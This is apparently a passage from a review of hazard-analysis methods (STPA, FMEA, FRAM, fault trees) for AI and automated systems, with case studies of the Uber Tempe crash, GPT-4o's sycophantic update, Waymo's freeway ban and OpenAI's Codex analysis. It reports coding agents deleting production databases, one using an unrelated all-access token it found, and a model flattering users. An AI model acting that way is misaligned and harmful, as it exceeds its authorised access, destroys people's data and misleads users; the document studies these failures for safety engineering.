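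For the full STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simpler diagram with three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent. They identified eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. In one scenario, the safety team correctly decides to stop an agent, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the agent has already done the damage. An analyst who looked only for mistakes in the team's judgment would find none. The constraint for the mismatch hazard is that the safeguards must always match the model's abilities, and if they don't, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

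The losses in this analysis are the developer's, such as stolen information and lost control of its own software. Carlucci and colleagues leave deaths and other harm to society to a separate, higher level of analysis. This keeps the diagram manageable, but it illustrates an objection in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that an analysis is valid only within the scope it sets. The more detailed the analysis is within that scope, the more easily a reader may mistake the completed analysis for proof that the system is safe. Here, a company could satisfy every constraint derived from its own losses and still expose other people to a danger that the analysis left out.

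### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

Barrett and colleagues report Leveson's view that controls often deteriorate because an organization becomes complacent after a long time without accidents. A later event then causes an accident, and investigators may focus on that event instead of the years of neglect before it.

Carlucci and colleagues studied this kind of decline with a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM describes a system as a set of connected activities and asks what happens when several of them vary a little at the same time. They modelled six activities, such as writing code with the agent, reviewing the code and setting company policy, and found four ways in which control could weaken without anything failing:

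- Staff grant more exceptions to the rules, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows.
- The company replaces the model overnight but keeps safeguards that it designed for the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of a change along with the code, so they tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

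The growing exceptions are especially serious because the same policies govern four of the other five activities. If the people who set those policies become more lenient, several safeguards weaken together, which would be a common-cause failure in a fault tree.

These patterns are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them inside a company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how they are supposed to work. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an AI that deliberately works against its controls. The researchers used language models in all three analyses and reviewed the output, but they warn that the models may have influenced which scenarios they considered. They discarded two other ideas, one because the company's existing safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it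 was a matter of ordinary software quality.

A company could check for some of this decline with records it probably already has. Carlucci and colleagues suggest counting the exceptions to the rules, noting their ages, and comparing the amount of code the agent writes with the number of people available to review it. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence. They did not rank the hazards, because doing so would require incident histories and other internal data that only the developers have.

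## Experiments and trials that test the hazard-analysis methods themselves

In most studies that applied FMEA or STPA to a learned system, the analysts also judged how well the analysis had worked. A fairer test is to have different people analyze the same system with different methods. Researchers have run only a few such tests, mostly on conventional systems such as brakes and cooling pumps.

### An experiment with students

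Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analyzed a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system to list safety requirements for the software. Each group used a different method for each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. The students had two hours of training per method and two hours per analysis, and did not know what the experimenters expected.

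| Mean of three analyses | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Coverage of requirement types | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Recall here is the number of requirements a group reported using one method, divided by the total reported using all three. Nobody had a list of the requirements the systems needed. If three groups list 20, 15 and 10 requirements, their recalls are 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, whether the system needs 50 or 5,000.

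The three mean recall values also add up to exactly 1. The sum would be higher if two methods had produced the same requirement and the total had counted it once. Either the methods never overlapped, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door, or the total counted duplicates separately. If it did count them separately, recall is each method's share of everything the students wrote down, and a group could raise it by splitting one requirement into two.

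Coverage is less prone to this problem because it counts types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or missing feedback. STPA's lead over FMEA on this measure is small. The list of types came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which presumably favors STPA.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the differences in recall are statistically significant. But the students worked in groups, so the test uses nine reports, three per method. The nine figures also aren't independent if a larger share for one method means a smaller share for the others.

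The experimenters had a stake in the result, because in the same year they presented a software platform for STPA and, with Leveson, published an STPA-based approach to software safety. They did not tell the students their hypotheses, but they counted and classified the requirements themselves.

### Comparisons on real systems

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues found much less difference between the two methods. They did the study partly because earlier comparisons had come from people involved in developing STPA. One of those comparisons found 19 safety requirements for a new air traffic procedure that two official documents had left out.

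Their own test case was a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. Sulaman had already analyzed it with STPA and listed 22 hazards, which in this study include missing or wrong signals. Beer, a testing consultant, then did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at that list and found 21 hazards.

Eleven of the STPA entries matched 13 of the FMEA entries. Another 11 were only in the STPA (the paper's text gives nine), and eight were only in the FMEA. Three of the hazards that only STPA found involve a car that brakes for no reason. One of the hazards that only FMEA found, in which the driver can't switch from automatic to manual braking, has the highest RPN in the table.

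The two lists contained broadly similar types of hazard, but the STPA list described causes in more detail. A different analyst applied each method, one an academic and the other a consultant with 20 years of industrial experience, so the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) compared an STPA of a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland with the plant's existing fault tree. The tree's basic events came from an FMEA, which listed 40 failure modes, and a separate study of human error, which listed four operator mistakes. The STPA included all 44. It also described the human errors more precisely, with scenarios such as an operator following the wrong procedure and connecting the pump to an empty tank.

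Koivisto, who works for an engineering consultancy, still concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took. The experts who discussed the results found the control diagram most useful, because it combined many documents in one picture. However, this cooling system has no automated control, so analysts had little opportunity to find software problems with STPA.

STPA did better in an exercise at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which wanted to know whether its staff could learn to review STPAs submitted by nuclear companies. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops with 59 staff members. They received descriptions of real control systems with design flaws that had led to incidents. Professional teams using standard techniques had overlooked the flaws, and the staff did not know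 about them or the incidents. In the workshops, groups of two to eight applied STPA to two nuclear systems, and every group found real flaws.

This is evidence that beginners with an expert on hand can use STPA to find things that professionals missed. It doesn't show that STPA finds more overall, because the organizers chose systems on which the standard techniques had already failed. A fair comparison would also include systems on which those techniques had succeeded, to find out what STPA misses. No parallel group analyzed the same systems with FMEA or fault trees. Some of the success could come from looking at the design afresh, or from participants suspecting that a training exercise contains a flaw. Thomas also had a stake in the result because he co-wrote the STPA handbook.

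The NRC staff were more cautious in a part of the report they wrote themselves. They noted that an STPA depends on the competence of the people who perform it. They said they did not understand well what affects the quality of an STPA and had no criteria for deciding who was qualified to perform one. They suggested reactor operator licensing as a possible model.

They were particularly concerned about plants that might use STPA to justify leaving out design diversity, meaning backup equipment of a different design that does not share the main system's faults. If the analysts missed a hazard in such a plant, there might be no second defence against it.

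Thomas also cites a 2013 report by the Electric Power Research Institute as independent evidence that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. Thomas and the institute have since worked together and presented further industry trials in 2020.

In the slides *System Theoretic Process Analysis*, Stirrup (2016), a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, objects to comparisons that count causes and to people selling STPA as superior to all other techniques. Stirrup calls STPA excellent for studying the connections between components, but complains that its supporters mainly compare it with fault trees and event trees, and not with HAZOP, which works in a similar way.

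### Whether two teams find the same hazards

To attribute a difference between two hazard lists to the methods, we need to know how much two teams' lists differ when they use the same method. The UK Ministry of Defence had a rare opportunity to find out when it paid two contractors to develop competing designs for the same land-vehicle equipment. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports how independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard logs and what they found.

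The two contractors followed the same safety standard and spent almost the same time on the early safety work, 344 and 350 hours. Both used checklists, experience from similar projects, and HAZOP, in which a team asks how a system could deviate from its intended design.

| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the first log | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards in the second log | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards in both | 22 | 35 |
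| Different hazards in total | 56 | 46 |

Halfway through, the two logs had only 39% of the hazards in common, close to the roughly 37% shared by the FMEA and the STPA of the car's braking system. The comparison is rough because the systems were different, but it suggests that two teams using the same method can disagree about as much as two analysts using different methods.

By the end, the contractors agreed on 76% of the hazards. Some of the remaining differences reflected their different designs. Some gaps were surprisingly simple. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

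The contractors also disagreed about how serious the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common, and they rated two hazards at opposite extremes, with one contractor choosing "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Many of the discrepancies arose because the contractors' designs differed, for example when one used more toxic materials.

Caseley and colleagues also estimated how many hazards both contractors had missed, with a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist tags some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch have tags. If the logs contain *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards, and *N*₁₂ are in both, the estimated total is

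*N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

For the final logs, this gives 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47 hazards, so the contractors together would have missed only one.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 35 obvious hazards and 100 obscure ones, and each team finds all the obvious ones and five of the obscure ones. Each team logs 40 hazards, and usually only the 35 obvious ones are in both logs. The formula then gives a total of about 46, but the true number is 135. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Agreement between the teams shows that they find the same hazards easy to spot, but it may be poor evidence of what they both overlook.

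Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, examined hazard studies of two chemical-industry processes, each run at several nominally identical sites. Teams were as likely to recognize a hazard at only one site as at all of them. Schmidt and Herbig, who work for a process-safety consultancy, argue that the value of a HAZOP lies in the discipline it imposes and its record of the team's partly subjective judgments.

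CAST, a method related to STPA, is used to analyze accidents that have already happened. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a trial in which safety practitioners applied CAST to a fatal crash. They received a finished control diagram and a list of 17 contributing factors, so they only had to match each factor to a part of the diagram and classify it. The researchers compared ten of the practitioners with one another. The median hit rate, or share of one practitioner's choices that another also made, was 57%, below the 80% the researchers considered acceptable.

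Agreement was no better when the same people repeated the analysis four weeks later, with an average hit rate of 54% against their own earlier answers. Two competing methods did no better overall. Most of the practitioners were new to CAST and had an hour for each analysis, so experts with more time might be more consistent. But an analyst using STPA also has to draw the diagram and think of the causes, which leaves more room for disagreement. At the NRC, groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results, but Thomas does not report how closely they agreed.

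### Analyses that reassure without informing

When only one team analyzes a system, nobody can compare its hazard list with another team's, and a long list can look thorough even if it omits hazards. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" to describe safety work that provides unjustified assurance. They find examples in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

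The more often analysts would approve a dangerous design, the less their approval should reassure us. Suppose they mark every hazard as controlled for 95% of safe designs and 90% of dangerous ones. Their approval then raises the odds that a design is safe by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06, regardless of how many hours the analysis took. If they approved only 10% of dangerous designs, the factor would be 9.5.

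To measure these rates, researchers would have to give analysts some designs with known flaws and some without. The NRC exercises used only flawed designs, so they don't show how often STPA would produce false alarms on sound designs. Researchers could plant the flaws themselves, as the Radiation Planning Assistant's developers did with errors in mock cases.

The objection is much stronger against using an analysis as proof of safety than against using it to improve a design. If an STPA leads the electronics shop to block double refunds, the block works even if the analyst overlooked ten other problems. Those overlooked problems become dangerous if the shop's managers take the finished table as a reason to remove the human supervisor. The NRC staff had a similar concern about plants that would rely on an STPA instead of diverse equipment.

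### Language models that perform STPA

STPA involves a lot of repetitive work, so researchers have started to give parts of it to language models, as others have with FMEA. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a language model first lists the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. Ordinary software then creates four entries for every command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a type.

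They tested the tool with five models on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. All five models were at least a year old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may do better.

Much of this gap probably arises before the tool creates any entries. If a model leaves a command out of its initial list, the tool creates no entries for that command, so checking all four types can't make up for an incomplete control diagram.

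Claude's larger number of entries isn't necessarily better, because the additional ones could be real dangers, the same dangers in other words, or mistakes. Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers score the analyses, which they describe as the most important check still to be done. Comparing the models is also difficult. An early version of the tool reported complete disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers.

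Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool, which they call "meta-STPA". The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer. The hazards include a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors and a system description that someone has altered to steer the tool's analysis. They used the analysis to derive 21 rules for what the model writes and eight for the software and procedures around it.

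To test whether language models would arrive at the same eight rules, the researchers had the tool analyze a description of itself and searched the output for matching keywords. A pair of models that included the newer Claude Opus 4.8 matched all eight, and a weaker pair matched three. But the models' instructions already contained the rules. With all the rules removed from the instructions, the weaker pair matched six.

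The keyword score also depends on the amount of text. The weaker pair matched four of the eight rules with a short description of the tool, and all eight with a longer description of the same components. Tetteh and colleagues report that they could not replicate an earlier result in which more rules had seemed to improve the score.

The 21 writing rules had a clearer effect. The researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad analysis, such as an invented safety standard. With the rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The researchers had not used these requests to write the rules, but the scoring reflects their own view of a safe answer. The test also measures only how a model responds to single requests, not whether it finds the hazards in a design.

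In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) asks whether AI assistance could introduce blind spots that accumulate unnoticed and are discovered only through incidents after launch. This could happen even if the model's suggestions are good, because an engineer who starts with 183 plausible entries may not search as hard for missing ones. Using several models would help only if they overlooked different things. Researchers could measure the effect by giving half of a group of engineers a model's draft and the other half only the system description, then counting the planted flaws each half finds.

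### From hazards found to accidents prevented

In these studies, STPA found about as much as FMEA or more, and usually explained causes in greater detail, but it often took longer. Doing a second analysis can matter more than which method is chosen. In the braking study, the STPA had 22 hazards and the combined list had 30. Halfway through the defence project, the better log had 45 hazards and the two logs together had 56.

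It is much harder to say how many accidents any of the methods prevents. A longer list of hazards prevents an accident only if someone acts on it and the accident would otherwise have happened. Caseley and colleagues describe older experiments by Suokas that compared hazard analyses with accident reports and found that HAZOP had identified 71% of the hazards in the reports. Comparing analyses with accident reports is closer to a test against reality than comparing them with pooled findings, but the reports leave out hazards that have not yet caused an accident. Suokas also found that analysts' skill was hard to predict. For example, the most experienced analyst in one case found the fewest hazards.

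A direct test of whether a hazard-analysis method reduces accidents would have to be enormous. Suppose industrial plants have one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation and a better method would halve this rate. Researchers would need about 45,000 plant-years with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to assign the methods at random, because companies that choose a new method may differ from others in their managers, budgets and equipment.

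## What accidents and deployed systems show

Nobody is likely to run a trial of that size, so the evidence from real use is mostly single cases. These are easy to misread, because people who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Once a car has hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, any competent analyst can find where that belongs in an FMEA. A fairer test is whether anyone had written the danger down, trained for it or guarded against it beforehand.

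### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The main steps, from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), were as follows:

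| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
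| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Too late to steer around it; software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |

Each time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. It could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk only for an object it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

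Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In any emergency that needed hard braking, the software first waited for the danger to pass or for the operator to act. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact. The operator was therefore the main safeguard, but she got no alert when the delay began.

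The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It lists her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's engineers set it to switch off whenever their system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the collision, Uber had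 also stopped sending a second employee in each car, so that it could run more cars.

A fault tree would have made the combined effect of these decisions hard to miss. Under the top event "the car hits someone crossing the road", an AND gate would have joined four events: Uber's software does not brake in time, Volvo's system does not brake, the operator does not notice, and the second employee does not notice. Uber removed two of the safeguards for unrelated reasons, and its one-second delay disabled a third when braking was most needed. The operator was the only safeguard left during that second, so looking at a phone was enough to cause a death.

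Most of this could have been known before the crash, because Uber already knew that people crossed the road there and that operators looked away. It trained its operators with motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met real ones "routinely" (the word in another passage of the NTSB report is "occasionally"). Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber also caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, nine of whom it dismissed, although managers rarely checked the in-car video.

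By contrast, an analyst in 2017 might not have predicted that the software would alternate between classifying the person as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. But it would have been enough to ask what happens if the software recognizes a person too late. The brake command would then also come too late, which is an unsafe control action of the third type in STPA.

Uber's test-car division had no safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also had the duties of a safety manager. The division's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but by the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect record over that many runs would be consistent with one fatal crash in every 17,000 runs. The Tempe crash therefore shows what can happen when a company tests without a systematic risk assessment, but not how well such an assessment works.

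Uber's later fixes are also weaker evidence than they look. Uber removed the delay, began keeping each object's earlier positions, changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. In a simulation of the crash, the newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles per hour. At 45 miles per hour, the speed on the Tempe route, removing the delay might have caused some unnecessary emergency stops, which an analyst would have had to weigh against the danger to pedestrians.

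### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later began to withdraw it. The update had made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In hazard analysis terms, the hazard is that the model can encourage someone in a crisis to pursue a harmful plan when nobody else is there to object. The company mentions mental health and risky behaviour as concerns but reports no specific injury.

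Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's benchmarks, including those for behaviour. The company's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but a small share of ChatGPT's users had tried it and seemed to like it, and the company went ahead because of their positive reaction.

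That reaction was less independent of the training than it appeared. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for replies that got a thumbs-up from users, and OpenAI then judged the trial partly by users' thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, that tendency both makes the model more agreeable and improves the trial results. A fault-tree analyst would treat this as a common-cause failure of the training and the trial.

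The update also combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations and of fresher data. According to OpenAI, each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An FMEA that examined the changes one at a time could have missed this combined effect. It would still have been useful, because an FMEA requires analysts to record how each failure would be detected. One function of a chatbot is to give people an honest opinion, and an obvious failure mode is that it agrees with everything. The analysts could have listed only the testers' impressions as a way to detect that failure.

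OpenAI writes that, looking back, its testers' comments "were hinting at something important", but this judgment is hard to separate from hindsight. OpenAI had already released several major updates to GPT-4o, and it does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had complained about the tone of every other update, a complaint would have been a poor reason to cancel a launch.

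The missing sycophancy test is much better evidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anyone who had tried to match each rule in the Model Spec to a launch test would have found this gap before April. OpenAI has since promised to add a sycophancy test and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements look good.

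### A coding agent deletes a database

PocketOS, a small software company, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives a first-hand account from Railway's side.

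The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It ran into a problem with its login details and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required a token, a key that lets a program give commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its website did not make clear which kind to choose.

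The founder of PocketOS said that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion removed the backups only from the list on the customer's screen, and that Railway recovered all the data.

When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing anything, so the customer could change their mind. When a program sent the same command through Railway's API, the interface for other software, Railway erased the volume immediately and permanently. In STPA, an analyst would list "delete a volume" once for each controller that can give the command and ask when it would be dangerous. The command is dangerous in the same circumstances whether a person or a program gives it, so the analysis would raise the question of why only deletions made on the website were delayed.

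The 48-hour delay is the best evidence in any of these cases that the hazard was foreseeable. Railway had already recognized that customers delete things by mistake and had built the delay as a remedy. The API lacked it because its users had mostly been deployment scripts, which do only what a programmer has planned. An agent chooses its own commands, so Railway could no longer assume that a deletion through the API was planned. Abdelwahab mentions no earlier test of what an agent might do with such a token. A coding benchmark would probably not have revealed the problem, since the command was valid and the API carried it out correctly.

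A similar accident was already public. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by a course organizer writing as alexeyondata, describes how the agent Claude Code wiped out his course platform in February 2026, including two and a half years of students' work. He had moved to a new computer without the file in which Terraform, a program for managing servers, records what exists. Terraform therefore began to build everything again and had created some duplicates before he stopped it. While the agent was removing them, he gave it an archive from his old computer. The agent restored the old file from the archive, then used Terraform to destroy everything the file listed, which was the real platform. The automatic backups disappeared too, and Amazon, which hosted the platform, took 24 hours to restore the data from a copy he could not see.

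Requiring a person to approve every deletion would not have prevented this one. alexeyondata read the agent's proposal to destroy the servers, found it logical and let the agent continue, because he wrongly believed that the file listed only the duplicates, an error in his process model. Earlier, the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

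Railway now delays every deletion through the API by 48 hours, and it also delays the deletion of backups. This main remedy works no matter who makes the mistake, as does the electronics shop's block on double refunds.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is the most favourable case. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents hazard analysis as one of several methods, along with simulation, tests of particular driving scenarios and monitoring of cars in service. Before Waymo starts driverless service in a new setting, it reviews the results of all these methods for the roads and conditions there.

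Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

Hazard analysis may have contributed to this, but nobody can say how much. Waymo's cars also don't get tired or drunk, they have sensors facing in every direction, and the company chooses where they drive. It also runs simulations and corrects its software after incidents. To isolate the effect of hazard analysis, researchers would need a second fleet with the same cars, software team and streets, but without the analysis. Uber's test cars had sensors on every side and kept to mapped roads too, but they can't serve as that comparison because the technology was at a much earlier stage and the company differed in almost every other way.

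In November 2026, a specific hazard turned up despite the good average. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that in another incident, a Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then suspended freeway rides across the country.

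The regulator used the word much as Leveson and Thomas do. A car among road workers is a dangerous state even if everyone gets out of the way, and the department acted before any loss had occurred. The 82% figure could not have settled the question because it is an average over all driving, and Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). If one mile in 10,000 passed a freeway closure, the entire record would include 27,000 such miles. Even if nobody had been hurt on any of them, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 9,000 miles.

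Roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, so a list of conditions for the operational design domain should include them. An analyst using STPA would also identify who gives the car commands, including the crew that puts out the cones and the officer who drives slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. If the car classifies the officer's vehicle as merely slow, overtaking it seems reasonable.

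This much of the analysis would be easy to write after the ban, and it is unclear from the news reports whether Waymo's engineers had written it before. They may well have, in which case the analysis found the hazard and the weakness was in the safeguard or in the evidence that it worked. The repetition is harder to excuse, because the danger was on record after the first car entered a work zone. Potter notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California.

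### From one accident to a rate

A single accident proves that a route to harm exists. After PocketOS, an agent with a forgotten token is no longer a purely theoretical danger, and an analyst can copy the scenario into the next STPA of a system that lets agents delete data. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the original engineers could have foreseen the accident.

Case reports don't contain the numbers needed to estimate how often hazard analysis would have prevented such accidents. The analysts have to list the hazard, the company has to act on it, and the remedy has to work. If, for example, the chances of these were 80%, 50% and 70%, hazard analysis would prevent 28% of the accidents. The chance that the company acts may be the most uncertain of the three. Uber had already caught operators with phones when it left them alone in the cars, and OpenAI's staff had discussed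 sycophancy without adding a test for it, so a longer list of hazards might not have changed either decision.

Publicly reported cases are also a biased sample. Reporters write about the agent that deleted a database, not about the thousands that may hold equally powerful tokens and have never misused them. Prevented accidents are even harder to count. If an engineer at another hosting company noticed in 2025 that its API lacked an undo period and added one, there was no accident to investigate.

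Investigators could reduce hindsight bias by giving analysts design documents from the day before an accident, mixed with documents from similar systems that have run without trouble. Railway's API would be a good first case for learned systems, because its two ways of deleting a volume already differed the day before the agent found the token.

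## Why the methods break down for general-purpose models

Railway's API had a known set of commands, but the language model that used it to delete a database could do countless other things, which makes the model harder to analyse. OpenAI ran into this difficulty in 2022 with a model meant only to write code.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI made Codex by further training a language model on code that programmers had shared publicly on GitHub. Programmers could use Codex through an API or through Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of a program. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI searched the API version for hazards.

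The hazard analysis of Codex began with tests of what the model could do. Engineers usually know what a system can do before they analyze its hazards, because they designed it, but nobody had designed Codex's abilities one by one. Codex handled two or three related variables in a program but had trouble with four or more. It could not correctly write programs whose parts run at the same time, or plan a large program from a general description.

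Khlaaf and colleagues then named four losses: direct harm, incitement to harm, discriminatory harm, and consequential error, in which false information leads people to bad decisions. They rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), much as the US military does. Each combination leads to a decision. A hazard rated 1C means stopping operations at once, 1D goes to senior managers, and 1E is acceptable after a management review. They published three sample entries:

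| Hazard | Rating | Some of the controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses Codex to help build a weapon or another safety-critical system | 1E | Limits on requests and on helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that harms some groups more than others | 2B | Usage rules, blocked suggestions, better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds bugs to code that already has some | 2B | Code-analysis tools, further training | 2C |

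The first entry is rated E solely because Codex could handle only narrow or tightly specified tasks. Coding agents passed that limit long ago. Changing the E to a C would turn an acceptable risk into a reason to stop operations, even though the hazard and its severity would be the same. This is why Khlaaf and colleagues planned to keep testing Codex's abilities.

The control in that entry is also puzzling. A limit on requests would normally make a disaster less likely, but here the severity falls and the probability stays at E. Both 1E and 3E are acceptable after a management review, so the control doesn't change the decision.

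A year later the framework's first author, Khlaaf, who was then at the security company Trail of Bits, criticized it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf writes that the framework's sources of hazards, such as "application" and "system design", were too general to guide a systematic search. It was also unclear how to carry out the assessment for a model with many applications.

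### Six assumptions

Analysts of pumps and brakes can usually take at least six things for granted that analysts of a general-purpose model can't. The three methods depend on them to different degrees:

| Assumption | If it fails in FMEA | If it fails in a fault tree | If it fails in STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use is known | Analysts can't rate severity | Analysts can name a top event but not its probability | Analysts can't list the losses or the dangerous contexts |
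| The system divides into parts with functions | There is no list of functions to start from | The tree stops at the model | Little changes, because the model can be one box in the diagram |
| Actions can be listed | Some failure modes are missing | Some branches are missing | The search for unsafe control actions has gaps |
| The system stays as analysed | Ratings go out of date | Probabilities go out of date | The diagram may survive, but the loss scenarios need checking |
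| The component does not react to being analysed | Test results make occurrence ratings too low | Test results make probabilities too low | The model's own reports are unreliable feedback |
| People agree on what counts as a loss | Severity ratings conflict | People choose different top events | The first step has no agreed result |

### Uses that nobody has listed

To address the first problem, Khlaaf proposes that a company declare an operational design domain for each intended use of a general-purpose model and carry out a separate risk assessment for each, instead of assessing the model by itself. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design under stated requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

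Khlaaf divides the domain into five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the harm arises, protected characteristics such as race, and assets. In one sample entry, the application is human health, and a skin-cancer classifier is more likely to miss cancer in patients who aren't white because its training data don't properly represent some groups.

Assessors are supposed to consider every subcategory and how it interacts with the others. Even counting only the main entries in Khlaaf's lists, a single application has 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations. An analyst could dismiss most of them quickly, but reviewing them all at one minute each would still take 106 hours.

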